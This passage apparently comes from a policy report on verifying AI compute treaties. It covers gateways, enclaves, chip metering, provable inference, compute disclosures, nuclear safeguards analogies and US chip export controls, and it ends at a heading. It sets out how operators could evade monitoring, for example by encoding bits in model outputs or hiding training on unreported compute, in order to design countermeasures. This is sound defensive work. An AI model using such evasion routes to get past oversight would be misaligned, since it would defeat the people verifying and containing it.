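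The gateway is meant to stop anyone from getting the results of a secret training run out of the building, though it wouldn't detect the run itself. It would also help with containment, since the weights of a permitted model would have to pass through the same device to leave the building.

An operator could try to smuggle information in the timing of data packets or in spare fields of their headers. The gateway would release packets on a fixed schedule and overwrite the spare fields with random numbers. Both sides would contribute to these numbers, so neither could use them to send a message.

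The largest remaining leak is in the AI's answers. If a rerun has to tolerate small rounding differences, the operator can choose among slightly different outputs and encode about 0.1 bits in each token. For a site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At this speed, an operator could send a one-terabyte model out of the building in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and the operator controls every answer, but it is still a good reason to insist on exactly reproducible inference. An operator who faked hardware failures instead could send only about 1,000 bits a day, enough for a short message but far too few to copy a model.

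Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the device in software but haven't built it. The simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other engineers have already rewritten packets at that speed, so a demonstration looks realistic, and Cankaya's group expects it to take a small team a few months. The gateway also works only if data has no other way out, so inspectors would have to rule out hidden radios and signals sent through the power lines.

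### Evidence from inside the chip

Secure enclaves are isolated areas in a processor that run code the machine's owner can't read or change. The processor can sign a statement about which code ran. The H100 has this feature, so in principle an operator could prove that it had run a particular safety test on a particular model without showing the model to anyone.

Ansari thinks enclaves are better suited to small tasks of this kind than to frontier training. The versions Ansari reviewed didn't support jobs on several chips at once, although Nvidia has indicated that support is coming. Researchers have also repeatedly broken Intel's SGX enclaves. Another problem for a treaty is that the manufacturer builds the signing keys into the chip, so the Chinese government would have to trust Nvidia, an American company, to vouch for American data centres.

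On-chip metering would count the operations a chip performs. In a design by James Petrie, thousands of small security blocks on the chip each keep a usage allowance that falls with every authorised computation. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari suspects that the blocks would have to be larger to include protection against physical attacks. It would be cheaper to use the performance counters that H100s already have, but Nvidia designed these for debugging and an owner could access them through the firmware.

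A reliable meter would solve the accounting problem, because the operator could no longer pass off a hidden job as low utilisation. The meter wouldn't show what the operations were for, so inspectors would still need reruns to tell 10^24 FLOP of permitted inference from 10^24 FLOP of forbidden training.

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues described in an April 2025 report for the British research agency ARIA. They would put the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which monitors all instructions and data going in or out. This processor could keep signed records of how much compute a job used and which data it trained on. Because it monitors everything, it could also help show what the chip did not do, such as any other training that week. If someone broke into the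 enclosure, the device would wipe its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the device is feasible, but say that early ones may have to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. Good physical protection could take several years. Ansari found no published estimate of how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip, and the slowdown could decide whether companies accept it. Petrie and colleagues also dropped their original idea of a device that enforces rules entirely by itself, partly because states would see that as a violation of their sovereignty.

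### Keeping the operator's secrets

The inspector holds hashes of the operator's data, which commit the operator to that data without letting the inspector read it. The trusted cluster receives only the records chosen for a rerun, and people outside the cluster should learn only whether the records matched.

To repeat even a few minutes of training, the cluster needs the model's full weights, so every check of a frontier training run would put a complete copy of the model in a building that a rival state helped to design. The cluster would therefore need at least as high a containment level as the site it checks. The operator also has to keep old data and weights for as long as inspectors may ask for them, which increases the amount of material that could be stolen.

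Both sides would also have to trust the cluster's chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found no single technique good enough to show that a capable adversary hasn't tampered with a chip during design or manufacture. Their gateway avoids the problem by letting each side check the other's equipment. A passive splitter on the inspector's optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything sent down it, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave. Other splitters let the inspector check the operator's equipment.

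A cryptographic proof can show that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret inputs, and anyone can check it without trusting the hardware. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) contrasts this with enclaves, which are fast but require trust in the manufacturer, and with rerunning training from saved weights, which takes little compute but gives only statistical evidence.

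The difficulty with proving what a chip has run is the overhead. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that a given answer came from it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists the verification of pacing requirements among the possible uses. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. If that factor applies to compute, proving one answer in every hundred would take nearly as much compute as producing all hundred. Proofs for training are further off, and *OVIG* (2026) describes their overhead as still too high for routine use on large models. Even if proofs added no overhead, they would cover only the jobs that the operator chose to prove, so they wouldn't reveal secret training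 on other chips.

### How close the tools are to use

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on compute. Some of them appear in more than one category because they have simple and advanced versions. These are the main examples:

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud providers' billing records, power monitoring to find large clusters, analysis of trade data, physical inspection, export controls |
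| Near term | Chip registries, location checks in software, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research | On-chip metering, enclaves that vouch for training jobs, proof of training, FlexHEG, off-switches in hardware |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several governments have signed electronically |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. Physical inspection is the only verification method rated as deployable now, but inspectors can't watch every chip all the time. The ratings come from published work, and Ansari chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed.

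Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against operators who disguise their work. The trials with current sensors have since begun to fill that gap, and FlashProve and the gateway design are also new. The mismatch remains, because none of this work provides a working on-chip meter or a way to verify a full frontier training run.

The field is still small. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes "a small group of engineers" working on the technology. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that a meeting in May on verifying AI development drew more than 100 researchers and engineers.

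A blogger who signs as David (in Somerville) and says he isn't an expert writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the tools weren't ready to deploy as of December 1. He thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that these tools would let them turn back on. States could verify a complete shutdown with inspectors and power meters, but the shutdown would also cut off AI services that more than a billion people use. Better workload verification would make a halt much less disruptive, and Plan A couldn't work without it.

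### Disclosing how companies use compute

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a simpler check that companies could start without new chips. Under *verified compute allocation disclosures*, a company regularly reports how much of its compute goes to research, customers and other uses, and an outside auditor verifies the report. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan to slow AI down needs something like this, unless the plan shuts off the chips altogether. Without it, a company could follow the rules on the compute that auditors see and break them on the rest.

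Companies already publish some of this information. In September, Anthropic released figures on its compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and it plans to have outside evaluators monitor them. Its later stock market filing broke down a half-year compute bill of $8.9 billion. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the money went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers.

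Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how full disclosure would work. The company logs every job, including who ran it, on which chips, for how long and, where relevant, with which model and data. People and AI systems then sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. The company adds up the chip-hours in a common unit and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In an invented example, 64 per cent of compute goes to capabilities research and 19 per cent to serving customers.

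Each disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 projects, chosen at random from those the company had classed as not improving capabilities. If a tenth of the compute in that category went to projects that did improve capabilities, the sample would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only a hundredth did, the chance would be 26 per cent. Someone would still have to recognise from the description that the project had been misclassified.

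Capabilities research may be difficult to distinguish from safety research, because much safety research also makes models more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, expect companies to relabel their work to escape a limit. They would rather count some harmless research as capabilities work than miss research that speeds up AI. This is sensible for a cap, but some useful safety work would then compete with capabilities work for the same limited compute.

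Larsen and Dean (2026), in a post also titled *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of a company's compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or Plan S.

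They also concede that the basic version of their audit is too easy to cheat. For example, a company could do research on rented compute that it doesn't report. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to deceive them. If that is 6 per cent of total compute, a company that reported 15 per cent could really be using 21 per cent, which is well over the cap but still a large cut from 64 per cent.

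The same error would be far too large for an agreement with a low training limit. Six per cent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would have been roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to exceed MIRI's strict threshold in about seven hours.

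## What nuclear verification teaches and where the comparison fails

Many proposals for inspecting AI borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. In both nuclear inspections and compute audits, an error of a few per cent can hide a serious violation.

### How safeguards work

Most states without nuclear weapons have promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to acquire them, and they let the IAEA check. The agency calls its checks safeguards. They work roughly like this:

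1. The state declares its nuclear material and describes the design of every plant that handles it.
2. Each plant keeps accounts of what it holds, receives and ships, and the state reports them to the IAEA.
3. Inspectors compare the accounts with the plant's records, and count, weigh or sample the material.
4. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened a container or moved something.
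5. The IAEA puts this together with other information about the country and publishes a conclusion every year. Its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council.

The IAEA doesn't promise absolute assurance. It tries to deter cheating by making early detection likely, and two numbers largely determine how often inspectors need to visit. A *significant quantity* is the approximate amount of material with which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. A *timeliness goal* is how soon inspectors should notice if that much goes missing. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, sets these goals against the IAEA's estimates of how long a prepared state would need to turn the material into weapon parts:

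| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal | Time to make weapon parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month | 1–3 weeks, or 7–10 days if already metal |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month | Same as plutonium |
| Either material in used fuel | Same amounts | 3 months | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year | 3–12 months |

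Cochran objects that a state could convert separated plutonium in less than a month, and that a month is too short for diplomats to stop it.

A bomb can be made with less nuclear material than the IAEA's "significant quantity". Moore (2025) reports in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium in its own rules, and estimates that the IAEA would need about twice as many inspections if it did the same. The agency is chronically short of money, so its threshold is partly a budget decision.

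### What measurement error can hide

At the end of each accounting period, usually a year, inspectors work out the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the beginning stock, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the ending stock. Inspectors would do the same calculation for the chips at a declared site.

If the material comes in countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. It is almost never zero at a reprocessing plant, where operators dissolve used fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. Some plutonium sticks to the equipment or ends up in waste, and every measurement is slightly off. The IAEA expects an error of about 1 per cent for plutonium at such a plant.

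Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives a formula for the smallest loss that the accounts can reliably reveal:

E = 3.29 × relative error × throughput

The factor of 3.29 allows a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 5 per cent chance of missing a real loss. Japan's Rokkasho plant was designed to separate about 7,500 kg of plutonium a year. With an error of 1 per cent and one inventory a year, E comes to 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. (Rokkasho is still unfinished after repeated delays, as nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026) reports.)

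More frequent accounting helps in principle. If inspectors could balance the accounts every week, the same formula would give less than 5 kg. But Lyman notes that a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so operators must estimate what is in the pipes while the plant runs. Britain's Thorp plant supposedly had a system for making these estimates fully working when a pipe began to leak. Solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium escaped into the building, and nobody noticed the loss for eight months.

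At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, the amount of material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg by 1994. The operator spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing equipment, and two years later had reduced the figure to less than 10 kg. Japan was a friendly country and the operator cooperated. Lyman doubts that the verification system would work against a hostile country.

### From plutonium to chips

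Chips are countable, so inspectors can treat them like fuel assemblies, with an expected value of zero for material unaccounted for (MUF). Serial numbers make chips even easier to track. A state could borrow nuclear material from another plant to fill a gap during an IAEA inspection, but a borrowed chip would have the wrong serial number.

The computations are more like plutonium in solution. Suppose a site with 10,000 H100s performs about 10^25 FLOP a month, and inspectors can predict that total with an error of 1 per cent. By Lyman's formula, the smallest hidden job they could reliably detect would be 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP. With an error of 3 per cent, it would be 10^24 FLOP, which is MIRI's strict threshold. Detecting a job of that size at a site with 100,000 chips would require predicting the total to within 0.3 per cent, which is the accuracy the IAEA expects of a uranium fuel factory.

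Accounting doesn't work at all for model weights. The material unaccounted for (MUF) equation assumes that material can't be in two places, so any theft creates a shortfall. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so there is no shortfall to detect.

| Nuclear safeguards | Equivalent for AI compute | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of material and plant designs | Declarations of chips, data centres and large training runs | A data centre's work can change within minutes |
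| Material accounting | Chip counts, and totals of the work done | Counts can be exact, but totals of work can't |
| Seals and cameras | Seals on ports and racks, cameras at the doors | A sealed rack can still run forbidden code |
| Inspections | Visits and reruns of sampled jobs | The same building may hold company and military secrets |
| Significant quantity | Chips that could break the limit between two counts | Falls as algorithms and chips improve |
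| Timeliness goal | Time to finish a forbidden training run | Hours at a large site |
| Additional Protocol (wider access, to find undeclared activity) | Searches for hidden capacity across the whole country | Computing leaves no particles for inspectors to collect |

Ownership also differs. Private companies run some nuclear plants, but governments have kept weapons design to themselves. In AI, companies do the most sensitive work. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that frontier laboratories can now change global security faster than states can write rules. A government that signed a compute agreement would be making promises about research it doesn't run and may not fully understand.

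### A significant quantity of chips

The closest equivalent to 8 kg of plutonium is the smallest number of chips that could break the limit before inspectors next count them:

chips = limit in FLOP ÷ (FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds between counts)

For H100s at 10^15 operations per second and 40 per cent utilisation, this gives:

| Time between counts | Limit of 10^24 FLOP | Limit of 10^25 FLOP | Limit of 10^27 FLOP |
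|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 960 | 9,600 | 960,000 |
| 90 days | 320 | 3,200 | 320,000 |
| 1 year | 79 | 790 | 79,000 |

The IAEA has used 8 kg as its threshold for plutonium for decades because the physics of plutonium doesn't change. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the 960 chips in the first row fall to 320 after one year and 12 after four. Inspectors would then have to count chips every ten days after one year, and every nine hours after four, to catch 960 missing chips before they could be used to reach that capability. Nobody could carry out inspections that often, so an agreement would need continuous monitoring or some way to slow algorithmic progress.

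The comparison is also inexact because a significant quantity of plutonium is roughly enough for a weapon known to work, while nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough material for one weapon after deciding to break its commitments. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. To do this, it limited Iran's centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and its stock of enriched uranium.

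Nuclear verification is easier because low-enriched uranium can't be used in a bomb until someone enriches it further. AI chips have no similar barrier, since those answering customers' questions need only different software to train a model. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips, which together could have performed 10^24 FLOP in about 25 minutes, or 10^27 in 17 days. The chips were spread over several sites and busy with other work, but a tenth of them could have performed 10^24 FLOP in about four hours.

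A limit on training therefore gives almost no breakout time if states keep their large data centres. An agreement could limit the number of chips, as the Iran deal limited centrifuges, but a one-year breakout time for a 10^24 FLOP training run would leave each country with fewer than 80 H100s. The alternative is to let each side quickly disable the other's chips, which is why Plan A puts American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

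### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Before 1991 IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq and found its declared material in order. After the Gulf War they learned that the declarations had been incomplete, because Iraq had also been running a large secret enrichment programme, partly at the same complex they had been visiting.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a model agreement that states can choose to accept. States that accept it report on more activities, including uranium mining, and let inspectors into more places. The agency will conclude that *all* nuclear material in a state is in peaceful use only if the state has accepted the protocol. But Lyman reports that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the wider powers couldn't ensure that inspectors would discover all hidden activity.

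Small hidden sites are also a problem in nuclear verification. Cochran cites an estimate that a secret centrifuge plant able to make roughly one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium a year would need about 500 square metres and less than 100 kilowatts, which is about as much power as 100 H100s use. But inspectors can try to track the uranium that a hidden centrifuge plant needs, while a hidden cluster needs only electricity and data.

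In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium. IAEA chemists analysed samples from the site and found signs that it had separated plutonium on more occasions than it admitted. A chip keeps no such trace of past work unless someone has built a meter into it. Detection also didn't bring North Korea into compliance. It refused access to two waste sites, expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

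Iran shows how outsiders can lose track of nuclear material when inspections stop. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not let the IAEA into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. In the quarter before the agency's November 2026 board meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. The agency's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 per cent, dates from the day the bombing began, according to *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (EconoTimes, 2026). That is about ten significant quantities, and nobody outside Iran can say where the uranium is.

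Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started first. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The four Western powers on the board accuse Iran of stonewalling. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), which gives the Iranian side, reports the ambassador's reply that this blames the victim and reverses cause and effect. Nuclear sites came under attack again in the war that began in February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Whoever is right about the law, a government that expects air strikes has a strong reason to keep the location of its equipment secret. A register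 of data centres would also serve as a list of targets, and MIRI's draft openly keeps military action as a last resort.

A long gap in monitoring would be at least as damaging for chips as for uranium. 1,000 unmonitored H100s could have performed nearly 2 × 10^25 FLOP in the 17 months between the first strikes and the November meeting.

### What rivals have accepted from each other

The IAEA is a weaker precedent for the United States and China than its reputation suggests. Both are among the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises, where inspectors check only facilities they select from a list the government offers. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's yearly conclusion for these states covers only the nuclear material in the selected facilities, and allows for the government to withdraw that material from safeguards. The IAEA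 has never policed a limit on American or Chinese weapons. A compute agreement would apply to the most important AI projects in both countries, so arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer match.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with the negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union in early 1963 over a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the treaty needed on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal.

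Neither number of inspections, three or seven, came from a seismologist. Suppose there were 50 suspicious tremors a year (an invented figure) and one was a nuclear test. Three random inspections would have had a 6 per cent chance of finding it, and seven a 14 per cent chance. Inspectors would have done better by picking the most suspicious events, but either number left a lot of doubt, and the governments disagreed about how much they could accept.

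New START, which took effect in 2011, shows that two rivals can limit their weapons and check each other's compliance. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. The two countries exchanged data twice a year and gave each missile and bomber its own identifier. Covers let inspectors count the warheads on a missile without seeing their design. The two sides carried out more than 300 inspections.

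New START didn't survive the collapse in relations between the United States and Russia. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though it said it would keep to the limits, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. Its methods had worked for the nine years before inspections stopped, and they would suit a count of chips well. They would be less useful for monitoring computation, because inspectors can't see what a chip is doing the way they could see how many warheads a missile carried.

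### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers an industry with many legitimate uses, as an AI agreement would. Inspectors regularly visit declared plants, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile members had declared. A member that suspects a hidden site can demand a *challenge inspection* anywhere in another member's territory. The inspected state can't refuse, though it can cover equipment and shut down computers to protect unrelated secrets.

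No government demanded such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A government that demands one and finds nothing embarrasses itself and invites a demand in return. The right to demand an inspection may still deter cheating, but there is no record of how it works in a real dispute.

This kind of inspection would also be too slow for AI. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to admit the team to the site. In those five days, 10,000 H100s could perform 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and staff could erase the records in minutes. Inspectors would probably still find the chips, because so many are hard to move. A compute agreement that included such inspections should shorten the delay to hours and make undeclared chips a violation regardless of their use.

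The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. After signing it in 1972, the Soviet Union built a secret germ-weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. Talks on adding inspections broke down in 2001, when the United States withdrew its support. Daley blames disputes over company secrets, defence research and exports, but also the technology. A missile silo is large, fixed and easy to recognise from space, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon, and the building around it may contain unrelated trade secrets. Data centres fall between the two, since satellites can see the large ones but not what they are running.

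### The case for an IAEA for AI

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Alliances and the cost of a bomb partly explain why the number is so low, but safeguards also let countries with nuclear energy reassure their neighbours that they aren't building weapons, and most governments have kept accepting those safeguards.

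*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that AI is in some ways easier to oversee than nuclear technology. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each sensitive item on the nuclear suppliers' control list, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Inspectors could also concentrate on the 5 to 10 largest companies. Belfield would copy the IAEA's practice of helping members benefit from a technology as well as checking how they use it, so that countries would gain something by joining.

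Belfield admits that the case weakens if algorithms improve a lot or developers learn to train across many sites, and both are happening to some extent.

The IAEA's record also shows that inspectors can protect secrets. In the early 1980s six countries agreed on how the IAEA should inspect centrifuge plants, whose machine designs are secret. Inspectors got surprise access to the centrifuge halls, under rules meant to limit what they learned about the machines. Since 1995 they have also collected dust from surfaces in the plants. The particles reveal how highly a plant has enriched uranium, but very little about how its machines work. Verifying AI workloads requires a similar test, one that can show whether a developer is following the rules while revealing very little about how its systems work.

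### Daley's warnings

Daley, a computing professor in Canada, considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare training runs above a certain size and let a joint secretariat monitor them, without having to stop them. Daley thinks even this could fail because three old problems of arms control make one another worse.

First, evidence of compliance also reveals secrets. To confirm that a run stayed below a threshold, a monitor may need chip counts, network layouts and utilisation figures. These also show how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Second, advances in monitoring can also make spying more effective. An AI system that detects forbidden runs could also work out a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking records, and a rival could keep those records and analyse them later with better systems.

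The third warning is that politicians decide how much verification is adequate. In the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The physics was sound, but nobody knew how practical the method was. Opponents assumed the worst case, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. Critics of an AI agreement will always be able to imagine another way to cheat and present it as proof that the agreement can't be verified. Harack and colleagues also treat the difficulty of proving a negative as a separate problem.

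Fear of spying leads a state to share less, which leaves more doubt. Opponents at home use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which in turn increase the fear of spying.

Daley's main remedy is *filterability*. The monitoring system should separate information about compliance from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what information leaves the site. Covers on warheads did this under New START, and Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway to do the same for data centres by sending inspectors only hashes. Daley says it is conjecture whether such a system would work against a determined state. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed widely about verification hardware for use between states. The optimists expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the pessimists thought it impossible.

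The loop is a convincing account of how talks could fail, but New START and the centrifuge inspections show that states can sometimes stop it. They agreed on a narrow question, accepted some remaining doubt and found a measurement that revealed little else. Daley's own example meets these conditions better than MIRI's draft, which would require inspectors to read code, follow researchers and find every cluster above 16 H100s. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) rejects any limits. Daley doesn't reject limits, but adds that a country confident of a lasting lead would have little reason to accept even a warning system.

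Daley also wants both countries to test monitoring tools together before their negotiating positions harden, measuring what each tool detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it raises an alarm. A group of scientific experts did this for nuclear tests, and its work became the basis for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's worldwide monitoring network. This process took two decades, whereas Plan A allows one or two years.

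## What export controls can and cannot verify

Nuclear, chemical and arms control inspectors all need some consent from the state they inspect. The United States has limited China's access to AI chips since October 2022 without China's consent. Its export controls are the best available evidence of how well a government can track chips abroad when the destination country doesn't want to help.

### How a chip control works

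The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. A sale goes roughly like this:

1. The exporter works out whether the chip exceeds a performance limit.
2. If it does, the exporter applies for a licence. BIS considers the chip, the buyer and the country, and for some combinations it presumes that the answer is no.
3. The buyer signs an end-user statement that says who will use the chips, where and for what.
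4. American officials may carry out an end-use check, which means visiting the buyer to see whether the statement is true.
5. Anyone who breaks the rules risks a fine or up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, which cuts it off from many American goods.

The main performance limit uses this measure:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

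An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The main limit is 4,800.

Anyone can check a chip's arithmetic performance score against its specification sheet, but chip designers can design around the limits. The 2022 rule covered only chips that also had very fast links to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower links. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. In 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed condition and added a lower limit of 2,400 for some chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368. Its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it very good at inference. A limit on arithmetic alone therefore missed much of what the chip could do.

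The later steps are much harder to enforce. Ansari points out that the controls depend on regulators being able to confirm how a buyer uses chips after the sale, notice when someone diverts them through a third country, and stop a restricted company from renting similar compute or combining slower chips. The controls give regulators no way to do any of this.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year in the early 2020s, covering every kind of controlled product from aircraft parts to chemicals. As a hypothetical example, if 150 checks a year went to AI chips and 1,500 foreign sites held them, each site would be visited on average once every ten years. A visit can confirm only that the chips were there that day.

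### The controls since 2022

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
| October 2023 | Wider performance limits, and licences for more than 40 countries |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | Diffusion rule for the whole world, and stricter checks by chip factories |
| April to August 2025 | US government blocks the H20 for China, then allows it again |
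| May 2025 | Commerce Department withdraws the diffusion rule |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for China to buy the H200, a faster chip |
| May 2026 | BIS confirms that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences |
| November 2026 | Licences for remote access, and for five more countries |

Many of these changes closed a gap that someone had already used. In 2024 TSMC found that processors it had made for another Chinese customer matched those in Huawei's AI accelerators. Since January 2025, factories have had to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise, for instance because BIS has approved its designer. In November, BIS narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A compute agreement could use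 the same presumption, because it makes the few companies with good information prove that a chip is harmless.

In other cases it wasn't clear what the rule had been. BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that sellers need a licence for any buyer whose ultimate parent company is in China, even if the buyer is elsewhere. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have been able to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months, but that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had been a gap.

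A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia and use them over the internet without moving them across any border, so customs officers have no shipment to stop. The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 addresses this by requiring a licence for controlled chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to align protections for remote access with the controls on physical shipments. BIS also began requiring licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, but exempted qualifying American companies there if the exporter files reports.

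A data centre's operator has to know who the customer really is, which is difficult if a Chinese firm rents computing power through a front company. Inspectors who checked the chips' location would not detect this, because every chip would be in its place.

### The diffusion rule

In its last week, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It is the closest legal precedent for making access to compute depend on security.

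The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Companies in the United States and 18 close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, and China, Russia and other embargoed countries could buy almost none. Everyone else was in the middle tier, where a buyer's allowance depended partly on its security:

| Buyer in a middle-tier country | Approximate limit in H100s |
|---|---|
| Small buyer without a licence | 1,700 a year |
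| Ordinary licensed buyers | 50,000 for the whole country through 2027 |
| Company with national approval | 320,000 in that country by the end of 2027 |
| Approved company from the United States or a close ally | 7 per cent of the company's own AI compute |

The text set the limits in total processing performance. The limit for ordinary licensed buyers was 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,800 each.

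Companies that wanted one of the two kinds of approval had to meet US security standards, including rules on buildings and staff and the "High" baseline that the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified cloud data. They also had to report on their chips and accept visits from US officials.

The rule allowed access to much more compute where security was good. At 40 per cent utilisation, a training run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 19 months on 50,000 H100s and about three months on 320,000. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

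This had most of the parts of a containment assurance level, including specific measures, evidence that officials could examine, and an approval that the company could lose. But it set a single security standard rather than a scale, and the standard depended on how many chips a company wanted rather than how dangerous its models were. The tiers also reflected alliances as much as security, so an insecure data centre in France could have bought chips while a very secure one in China could never have qualified.

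The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on May 13, 2025, two days before most of its requirements would have applied, so nobody found out whether it would have worked. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Poland, for example, was in the middle tier while Germany was in the top one. Countries are likely to make the same complaint about a treaty with graded security unless every member, including the two that write the rules, has to meet the same standard for the same kind of model.

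### How many chips get through

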